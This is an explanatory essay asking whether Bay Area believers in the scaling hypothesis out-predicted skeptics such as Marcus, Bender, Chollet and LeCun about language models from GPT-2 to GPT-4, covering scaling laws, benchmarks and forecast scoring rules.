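# Did Bay Area scaling believers out-predict outside skeptics from GPT-2 to GPT-4?

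## The models, the scaling laws and how a forecast is scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Between February 2019 and March 2023, OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released a series of them, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2 could write reasonable prose on a familiar topic about half the time, while GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam. At least up to GPT-3, OpenAI made the models much larger but changed their design very little.

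The scaling hypothesis is the claim that training simple neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from adjustable numbers called parameters, not hand-written rules) with ever more parameters, data and computing power is enough to produce ever more general abilities. Scaling believers are people who publicly supported this claim for language models before GPT-4, wherever they lived. Some worked at OpenAI. Others belonged to the rationalist community, a network of writers and readers around the website LessWrong and related blogs, with a centre in Berkeley and members worldwide. The skeptics, including many academics and industry researchers, publicly argued during the same period that larger language models would stop improving or would lack some ability they named.

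After GPT-4, the believers began to claim that they had been right. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about where AI was heading. *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (Garfinkle, 2025) quotes its opening line: "You can see the future first in San Francisco." Aschenbrenner wrote that perhaps "a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs" understood what was coming. He wrote that others had derided these people as crazy a few years earlier, but that they foresaw the recent progress because they "trusted the trendlines."

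That claim combines three questions that can have different answers. We can check who was more accurate if both sides made definite enough predictions. It is harder to establish why one side was more accurate. The believers may have had a method that anyone could have copied, seen unpublished results at work, or made one bold guess that turned out to be right. Whether their record should earn them trust now depends on which explanation is correct. An employee who knew the results early needed no special judgment to be right, and loses that advantage on leaving the company. Someone who correctly extended a public curve may not know what happens when the curve bends. The answer has practical consequences, since Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026 that Aschenbrenner was running a multibillion-dollar hedge fund on the essay's principles.

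### Next-word prediction, loss and compute

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced the model. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. This process repeats over billions of tokens.

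A large body of text contains examples of many tasks. An article may end with a summary, and a quotation in French may appear beside its English translation. A program that predicts such passages well has to learn something about summarizing and translating. OpenAI gave this as the reason GPT-2 could attempt these tasks without being trained specifically for them.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually appeared. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 on it. At 10% the loss is 2.30, and at 1% it is 4.61. Researchers average this over many tokens of text that they kept out of training. A loss of zero would require complete certainty about every token, and real text is too unpredictable for that.

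Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For each token, every parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Training compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

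### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the first GPT, and was trained on 8 million web pages. Unlike earlier models, it could write prose that stayed coherent for a page or more. It also set records on several language tests without training on them specifically. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to; the previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. But its text repeated itself and changed the subject for no reason, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller model because it feared misuse of the full one.

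GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept nearly the same design and trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to test the effect of size alone. Their main finding concerned in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without further training. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described this ability as mostly absent in GPT-2.

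When the prompt included some worked sums, GPT-3 got all two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones and only about a quarter of four-digit ones. The version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums right. To check that GPT-3 had not just memorized the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17. They also showed about 80 people a mix of real news articles and articles written by GPT-3, each around 200 words long. The readers told them apart 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it could not spell words backwards.

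ChatGPT reached the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI built it by taking a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and training it further on conversations that human trainers had ranked by quality. AIwire (2022) repeated OpenAI's description of a chatbot that could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and turn down improper requests, and listed writing and debugging code among its uses. The underlying model existed for most of a year before the public could talk to it, and that gap matters when judging forecasts.

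OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave neither the model's size nor its training compute, citing competition and safety. The model accepted images as well as text. OpenAI reported that it scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. A reanalysis by Martinez, cited in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), compared GPT-4 with more representative groups and placed it lower, at the 68th percentile of July test takers and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. Even by those figures, GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3.5. The improvement was uneven, however, and GPT-4 stayed below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

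### Power laws and the GPT-3 fit

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and believers cited its curves for years. They trained many language models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute, as long as a shortage of one did not limit the gains from the others. Design details, such as the network's depth or width, mattered much less.

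The shape of those curves is a power law. In its simple form the loss L depends on compute C as

L = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Its main property is that multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor, wherever on the curve one starts. Plotted with both axes on a logarithmic scale, where each step along an axis is a multiplication by ten, the curve becomes a straight line. That is the "trendline" of Aschenbrenner's phrase, and anyone with a ruler can extend it.

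Brown and colleagues fitted such a line to their own models. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, writes the fit out with C in petaflop/s-days:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

For GPT-3, with C at 3,640, this gives a loss of about 1.73. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895, a cut of about 10%. A hundred times as much brings it to 1.39, and a thousand times to 1.24. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. Both believers and skeptics could therefore find support in the same line, since the loss falls steadily but large reductions require enormous increases in compute.

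Branwen put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it. But the 3.3 is in base-2 logarithms, while the formula for GPT-3's loss uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by closer to a quarter. The jump in abilities that struck people in 2020 therefore came with a smaller drop in loss than Branwen's essay suggests.

Branwen argued that a small drop in loss can matter because most of any text is easy to predict, so a model can get the interesting parts wrong and still have a low average loss. For example, in a sentence about a woman called Janelle who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, a model that picks "he" or "she" at random will make errors any reader would notice. Yet Branwen estimated that always getting such pronouns right would improve the average by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this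 view, a model needs reasoning and common sense to make the last small gains in loss. This is a reason to expect some new abilities from lower loss, but not a way to predict which ability will appear at which loss.

A fitted curve also may not hold outside the range of data it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models, not theorems, and its basic formula includes a floor below which loss cannot fall. The GPT-3 fit has no floor, so if extended far enough it predicts a loss of almost zero, which is impossible. Kaplan and colleagues said that the trend must flatten at some point, though they had not yet seen any sign of this. With GPT-3, the trend continued across another hundredfold range of compute, and Brown and colleagues reported at most a slight departure from it.

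By GPT-4, the method had become routine engineering at OpenAI. Its staff fitted a curve, this time one that levels off at a minimum loss, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, they predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code. The prediction was very close, though OpenAI said some capabilities remained hard to predict.

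### MATH and MMLU

Loss is hard for outsiders to interpret, so forecasters tend to ask about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Two benchmarks come up repeatedly in forecasts from these years, and largely the same researchers made both.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the earlier benchmark. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. One of the easier questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the answer is 76 because both ends count. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions did hardly better than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would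 score about 89.8%. Ordinary people recruited online scored 34.5%.

| Model | Public date | Parameters | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | not given | no comparable score |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,640 | 43.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (behind ChatGPT) | November 2022 | not given | not given | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not given | not given | 86.4% |

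MATH is harder, and it has no answer options to guess from. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. One problem asks how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. Two yellows make one group, and two different colours out of four make six more, so the answer is 7. A computer marks the final answer right or wrong, with no credit for the working.

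The models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. The largest GPT-3 scored 5.2%, less than a GPT-2 model that the researchers had first trained on mathematics exercises. For comparison, they gave 20 of the problems to a few university students. One who did not like mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

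*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* also makes a forecast from these results. If the trend with size continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which is impractical, so real progress would probably have to come from new algorithms. The paper's pessimism about scale was specific to MATH, since it also says that larger models were solving most other text-based tasks. MATH is therefore an unusually good place to compare the two sides, because extrapolating the trend itself implied that scaling alone would fail.

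### Brier and logarithmic scores

Suppose that in 2021 two people forecast whether any model will solve more than half of the MATH problems by a fixed date. One gives it an 80% chance and the other 30%. Neither forecast will turn out to be simply right or wrong, so forecasting researchers use scoring rules to measure how close each probability was to the outcome.

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

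| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

The middle row belongs to someone who knows nothing and says so. Anyone whose average over many yes-or-no questions is worse than 0.25 on the Brier score would have done better to answer 50% every time. (Some graders add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every Brier figure, so scores from different contests are not always comparable.)

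Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Giving 99% to an event that fails to happen scores 0.98 on the Brier rule, close to the maximum of 1. The logarithmic score for the same mistake is 4.61, and it has no maximum. Giving 100% to an event that fails to happen scores infinity, which makes the forecaster's average infinite no matter how good the other forecasts are.

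Language models are also trained on the logarithmic score. A model's loss is its average logarithmic score for predicting the next token, over millions of tokens. People who forecast AI make far fewer predictions, often only a handful, and one question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the event in the example happens, the person who said 80% scores better, but that doesn't show that 30% was too low, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten.

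## The case that scaling believers saw it coming

The best-known argument for the scaling hypothesis explains why a program trained only to predict text should learn to reason if it is large enough, but it contains no probabilities to score. Gwern Branwen set it out at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, in the months after OpenAI published GPT-3, though people at OpenAI had already given shorter versions.

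### The pretraining argument

Branwen follows a model through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and looks at what it still gets wrong at each point. The losses are in bits per character, which uses base-2 logarithms. Branwen took them from watching small networks train, so they illustrate the order of events and are not measurements of GPT-3.

An untrained model treats all 256 possible values of a character as equally likely, which gives a loss of 8 bits. It first learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears every five characters or so. This lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and it happens quickly because every character in the training text is an example. Next, the model learns words and can often complete one from its first half. Together with punctuation and plurals, this lowers the loss to 3 or 4 bits, and the model's output is now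 correctly spelled but meaningless. This stage is slower because any particular word appears only occasionally.

After that, the model has little left to learn from patterns within words, so it has to improve by learning the relations between them. It learns that "Washington" is more likely if "Jefferson" has just appeared, and the loss falls below 3 bits. Then word order begins to matter, and the model learns what "after" implies about the next word from many passages like "Jefferson was President after". At around 2 bits, its sentences start to mean something, although it may still put the two presidents in the wrong order.

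Each further gain is smaller and harder to achieve. Most of the remaining errors affect the average even less than a wrong pronoun does. For example, a story might call a man alive and then, ten sentences later, dead. Any reader would notice, but fixing such mistakes improves the average by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. To avoid them, the model has to account for who has died, what a freezer does to ice cream, or what each guest at a dinner is plotting against the others.

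Branwen estimates that people guessing the next character of a text achieve about 0.7 bits per character, and the models were still more than 0.4 bits worse. Branwen claims that this gap consists of exactly such errors, so closing it would require whatever people use to avoid them. But the human figure is uncertain. Branwen quotes an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who asked people to guess letters in 1951 and arrived at a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits, which is wider than the gap.

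Branwen compares the last small gains to rare decisions in a human life. Most of what people do is routine, like picking up a mug or walking down stairs, and almost everyone can do it. But one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison, and it would barely change an average over all that person's actions.

The argument also gives a reason why size should matter. A model can predict sums by storing the answers, and for tens of thousands of sums this may take no more room than a general method of addition. But the internet contains far more sums than that, so with enough text and parameters, the most compact way to predict them all is to learn addition. Branwen suggests that in-context learning arose in the same way, and that GPT-2 was too small for it or had not been trained for long enough.

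Still, Branwen had never found the pretraining argument convincing, and compared it to a magic trick. A model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand a great deal, but that doesn't show that any real model will predict that well. Theorists had already devised algorithms that solve AI on paper but need a computer larger than the universe to run, and pretraining could have been another. The traces of logic and causality in text might be so faint that learning them would take more text than exists. The network design might be unable to represent abstractions. Or a model might keep absorbing facts forever, because learning facts lowers the loss faster than learning to reason.

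GPT-3 surprised Branwen, the writer who made the believers' case most fully, even though it seemed to prove that case. Branwen had looked at the large language models of the previous year or so and thought the curves were starting to bend, so that going much beyond 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. Branwen changed his mind when GPT-3, which was well past that size, stayed on the trend. He knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of when its new abilities would appear.

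In a footnote to the essay, Branwen guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's. He estimated that closing the gap along the same curve would have cost something like $10 trillion in 2020, falling to perhaps $1 billion by 2038 if hardware and algorithms kept improving.

A forecaster needed both the scaling laws, which were evidence that loss would keep falling, and the pretraining argument, which gave a reason to care about lower loss. Someone with only the scaling laws would have known that GPT-3 would predict text better, but would have had no particular reason to expect it to do arithmetic.

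### Moravec, Sutton, Sutskever and Amodei

The oldest part of the scaling idea is that computing power determines how fast AI advances. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that by the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was plainly too weak for even basic real-time vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held the prevailing view that existing computers were good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

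Moravec's later forecasts were written down when he made them. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that the retina does the work of a computer running 1 billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) extended the trend in hardware prices and projected that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s.

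Branwen was struck by how well this held up. Moravec had also said that AI would have to wait for affordable machines, because the owners of supercomputers would reserve them for work like physics simulations. The deep learning boom did begin on affordable hardware in 2012, with a graduate student using two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. The forecast fits GPT-3 less well, because Moravec was predicting the price of hardware for robots and had in mind a machine costing around $1,000, while GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train. The idea of using all that computing power to predict text came from elsewhere.

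Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for good results), published "The Bitter Lesson" in March 2019, a month after GPT-2. He reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concluded that general methods which use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. Believers often cite the essay, but it makes no forecast about language models, and Sutton is not a believer in them. In *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paraphrased Sutton's objection that a system which learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute. The essay is good evidence that a respected researcher had stated the general principle in print, but it doesn't show that he foresaw GPT-4.

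In his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 8 May 2020, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that the ideas behind deep learning had existed for years, but the field had lacked data, compute and "conviction" that the combination would work. He was recalling the years around 2012 and talking about networks trained on labelled examples, not language models. He also said it had been quite rational for doubters at the time to ignore neural networks, because they had not been the best method for almost anything.

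Sutskever's remarks about language models in the same interview are more useful, because they were on record three weeks before the GPT-3 paper. Asked whether larger models would keep getting better at language, he replied, "Probably." He also gave a short version of the pretraining argument, in which a small model learns characters and spaces first, then common words and spelling, then syntax. Only when it runs out of syntax to learn does it begin to pick up meaning and facts, and for that it has to be larger. As evidence, he cited an experiment from a few years earlier, in which OpenAI had trained networks to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. When the researchers went from 500 units to 4,000, one unit began to track whether a review was favourable, which no unit in the smaller network had done.

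The conviction also weakened over time. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was ending, and he expected another hundredfold increase in scale to help but not to transform what models could do.

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic. In the 2026 interview, he told Patel about an internal document from 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to Amodei, the hypothesis was that clever new techniques matter very little and seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that can keep making use of more of all these, and two technical conditions that keep training numerically stable. The document covered games and robotics as well as language.

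The evidence for the 2017 memo is what Amodei said about it nine years later. Its date is slightly uncertain, because Amodei also said that the first GPT had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI released that model in June 2018. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, says that Amodei was not rewriting history. That seems likely, because he co-authored the 2020 scaling-laws paper, as one would expect of someone who had held this view for some time. But the memo can't be checked for omissions or errors. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that he and a group of colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to recognize scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020.

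An earlier interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* from 2023, explains where the belief came from. Amodei's first job in AI was at the Chinese company Baidu, where he was told to build the best speech recognition system possible. He added layers, trained for longer, added data, and saw the same steady improvement each time. He thought this was specific to speech until he saw it in robotics and the video game Dota, and by 2017 he thought it was general. Language appealed to him because predicting it involves so many different problems. For example, continuing a story in which Chuck moves an object while Mary is out of the room requires tracking what Mary believes.

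If Amodei remembers this correctly, it is evidence that believers didn't just make one lucky guess about language, because the same pattern had already appeared in several unrelated fields. But he recalled being only about 50% confident in 2019, and after GPT-3 he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning might be a better use of compute than more scaling. Looking back in 2023, he thought he had been wrong about most things.

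### OpenAI's bet and its rivals' caution

What people spent money on before GPT-3 is some of the best evidence of what they believed. In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 system trained on two graphics cards, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. It warned against being confident that the growth would soon stop. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of the journalist Karen Hao's reporting, OpenAI found that it needed far more to keep pace with DeepMind, and in early 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at a hundred times their money.

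Branwen saw this as a startup-like bet on an important truth that others had missed. Training GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million, a lot for a research project but very little for Google, which owned two laboratories that could have done the same. GPT-3 took only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, so DeepMind had already trained a system on nearly that scale.

Branwen thought neither of Google's labs had built it because Google Brain was too practical and DeepMind held a weaker form of the scaling hypothesis. Google Brain would train very large models mainly when it could see a use for them in a product like Google Translate. DeepMind's leaders, in Branwen's view, had Google's money and no reason to hurry. They expected to reproduce the brain's abilities one at a time, inventing an algorithm for each, and would spend heavily on an ability only once they had found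 a design that could scale.

Branwen was an outsider inferring the laboratories' motives from what they published and said, but the published models fit the account. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, the next largest model of the same type was still Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters. Other companies were also making their language models larger, but GPT-3 was ten times the size of Turing-NLG.

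This is why believers give spending more weight than talk. After GPT-3, many researchers said its success had been obvious, but some of them worked for companies that could have built it first and did not. Branwen's advice was to "pay more attention to what people do rather than what they say". OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AI would match human abilities in general, and Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* that half of them thought it likely within 15 years. Because they risked nothing by voting, the vote is weaker evidence of what they believed than a decision to put millions of dollars into one model.

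But spending doesn't show how confident the spender was, because it also depends on how much success would be worth. If a training run costs $5 million and success would be worth $100 million, it makes sense to try at any chance above 5%. OpenAI also had less to lose than its rivals. As Branwen pointed out, it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so a failed bet on scaling would have left it little worse off. The spending shows that OpenAI's leaders took scaling much more seriously than others did, but they could have put the odds of success at Amodei's 50% or a good deal lower.

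In 2020, Branwen also expected OpenAI's rivals to remain too set in their views to chase it until it was too late. But by May 2022, Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* described both Google laboratories as giving priority to scaling.

### The reception of GPT-3

Believers say that most of the field was disappointed by GPT-3, and their main source is again Branwen. In 2020 Branwen wrote that the paper had met with remarkably little interest and some snide remarks. In the 2022 essay Branwen went further, writing that the consensus had been "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", and that half a year later, when the paper had won a Best Paper award, researchers were explaining that they had predicted it all along. Branwen doesn't count opinions in either essay, and a lack of discussion doesn't necessarily mean disappointment. The quoted phrase is also the title of a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous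 writer nostalgebraist, so at least some of the disappointment came from within the rationalist community.

The believers' strongest claim is that GPT-3 landed close to the curve Kaplan and colleagues had published four months earlier, and that holds however many people were disappointed. Sutskever had also publicly explained, before the GPT-3 paper came out, why a model with lower loss should begin to grasp meaning. As a co-founder of OpenAI, he may already have seen GPT-3's results, but the experiment with Amazon reviews was several years old by then.

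Branwen complained that the experts who dismissed scaling had offered nothing comparable. They gave reasons why it could not work but no numbers that might have proved them wrong. Branwen challenged anyone still certain that human-level AI was many decades away to say whether they had made written predictions of GPT-3's abilities, and what specific task or figure would change their minds. The believers had not made such written predictions either, but they had said which way the curve would go and why it would matter.

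## The skeptics' case and what they predicted

At least one skeptic had already offered something testable when Branwen accused the skeptics of not doing so. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which included simple stories that GPT-2 could not continue sensibly. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave a total of five. When a prompt put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave a total of 24. Anyone with access to a larger model could check whether it did better on the same prompts.

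Many skeptics made claims both about what language models could do, such as whether they could count cookies, and about how they worked, such as whether they kept track of the cookies or only of the words. They used a model's failures to support their account of how it worked. Testing a new model can quickly settle whether it can count cookies, but right answers are weaker evidence about how it works, because it might have reached them by a shortcut. A larger model's success could therefore refute a skeptic's prediction without refuting the theory behind it.

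### Marcus on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the old question of whether a mind can learn everything from experience or needs some built-in knowledge of things like objects, time and cause. GPT-2 had almost none of this knowledge built in. Marcus granted that it wrote fluently, kept to a topic and coped well with typing errors. It also correctly answered that someone who grew up in Rome probably speaks Italian. But it got only one of five less famous places right, answering Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. He concluded that it had learned which words go together but not what they mean.

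Marcus mainly disputed Sutskever's claim, made to *The New Yorker*, that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. He replied that people understand many sentences they could never have predicted. Shakespeare's audience didn't expect him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they understood him. Marcus argued that understanding a story means working out what has happened to whom, and that a program can write fluently without doing that. Predicting that some number will follow "the total number is" is much easier than counting the trophies. Branwen starts his pretraining argument from the same gap between fluency and understanding but reaches the opposite conclusion.

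In *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), Marcus proposed a hybrid system with explicit knowledge and reasoning built in, as an alternative to ever-larger training runs.

Users who retyped the January prompts into GPT-3 found that it handled them well, so the prompts no longer showed a limit of the newest model. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, then wrote new ones. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran the tests for them. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), published in August, lists six failures. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit. The oldest prompt came from a 1972 doctoral thesis. Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top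 because he already has one, and the natural next line is that he will make her take it back. GPT-3 wrote that he would get a top.

Marcus and Davis admitted that rewording could help. When they turned the juice story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous and safe mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". But they objected that nobody could know in advance which wording would work. This was a better argument than the failures, because it still applied when GPT-3 answered correctly. A person who needs advice about a drink doesn't already know the answer, so they can't keep rewording the question until GPT-3 gets it right.

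The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples avoid the*, doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the mistakes of the last, because enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. Later versions did avoid most of those mistakes. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander used Marcus's lists of such flaws to argue that scale kept fixing them. In a reply that Alexander quotes in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Marcus accepted that right answers had become more likely from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but not that the underlying problem had gone away.

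### Bender and Koller, Chollet and LeCun

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, argued mainly about how language models learn. In a 2020 conference paper they defined meaning as the link between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to achieve. A model trained only on text is given just the words, so they concluded that it has no way to learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people sending messages. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to fend it off with some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the messages.

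Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear prompt and a simple sum, and it handled both badly. GPT-3 could do such sums, as Brown and colleagues had just reported, and later chatbots give sensible advice about the bear. These successes don't refute the argument about meaning, because it defines meaning as a link to the world. Under that definition, no number of right answers can prove that a text-only model has it. GPT-4 is also an imperfect test of the argument because it takes images, and Bender and Koller accepted that information from outside text might make a difference.

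François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced a harder test, ARC, in November 2019. He separated skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. With enough training data, a developer can make a system highly skilled without making it any more intelligent. A good exam score therefore proves little if the model has read thousands of similar exams. ARC is meant to avoid this problem by making every puzzle new. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one grid into the other, and applies it to a fresh grid.

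Scaling hardly improved scores on ARC. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing time. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering, so the jump did not come from size alone. Of all the skeptics' tests, ARC stayed the hardest for language models between GPT-2 and GPT-4. But o3's later success counts against anyone who took the early scores as proof that language models would never do well on it.

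Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, made a much riskier prediction. In episode *#258* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 22 January 2022, he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it, which obviously moves the object too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even "GPT 5000". He thought text contained only a tiny fraction of what a machine needs to know about the world, and that a machine would have to learn basic physics from something richer, such as video, much as a cat learns by watching.

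Aschenbrenner later pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 easily answered such questions a year after the interview, and users had already got the right answer from GPT-3.5. LeCun seems to have assumed that a model can learn only what some sentence states outright, but a model can learn the general rule from the many descriptions of trays, tablecloths and overturned tables in text. The failed example doesn't refute his wider argument, because describing what happens on a moving table takes far less physical knowledge than clearing one. He kept making that argument, and PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying "Scaling is saturating" and reports that he expects progress in robots from models that simulate a world for them to train in.

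### A doubter inside the rationalist community

The writer nostalgebraist, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, had by 2021 run a Tumblr bot on models of four different sizes and read tens of thousands of samples of their writing. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a draft written in July and posted unfinished in November, nostalgebraist (2021) accepted most of the believers' argument, including that loss would keep falling and that a model with low enough loss would have a large share of all human abilities. But nostalgebraist doubted that each affordable increase in scale would make models smarter fast enough to matter. The abilities people care about might emerge only with the last small reductions in loss, which might take ten times as much compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times as much.

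Believers answered that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2. But on most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did only about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. nostalgebraist suspected that small models already had many of these abilities and that larger ones were partly just better at working out the task from the prompt. A hundred examples can't teach anyone French, for instance, yet they improved GPT-3's translations from French. Another pseudonymous writer, janus, found that GPT-3 often didn't attempt a translation without examples, which probably explains the improvement.

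nostalgebraist concluded from this that larger models would be highly useful for routine language work, but would not be "'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not", or really in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would get better at sounding as though they reasoned abstractly, but this would achieve little. GPT-3 had written a Harry Potter plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in hospital, and nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would still make this kind of mistake, though a little less often.

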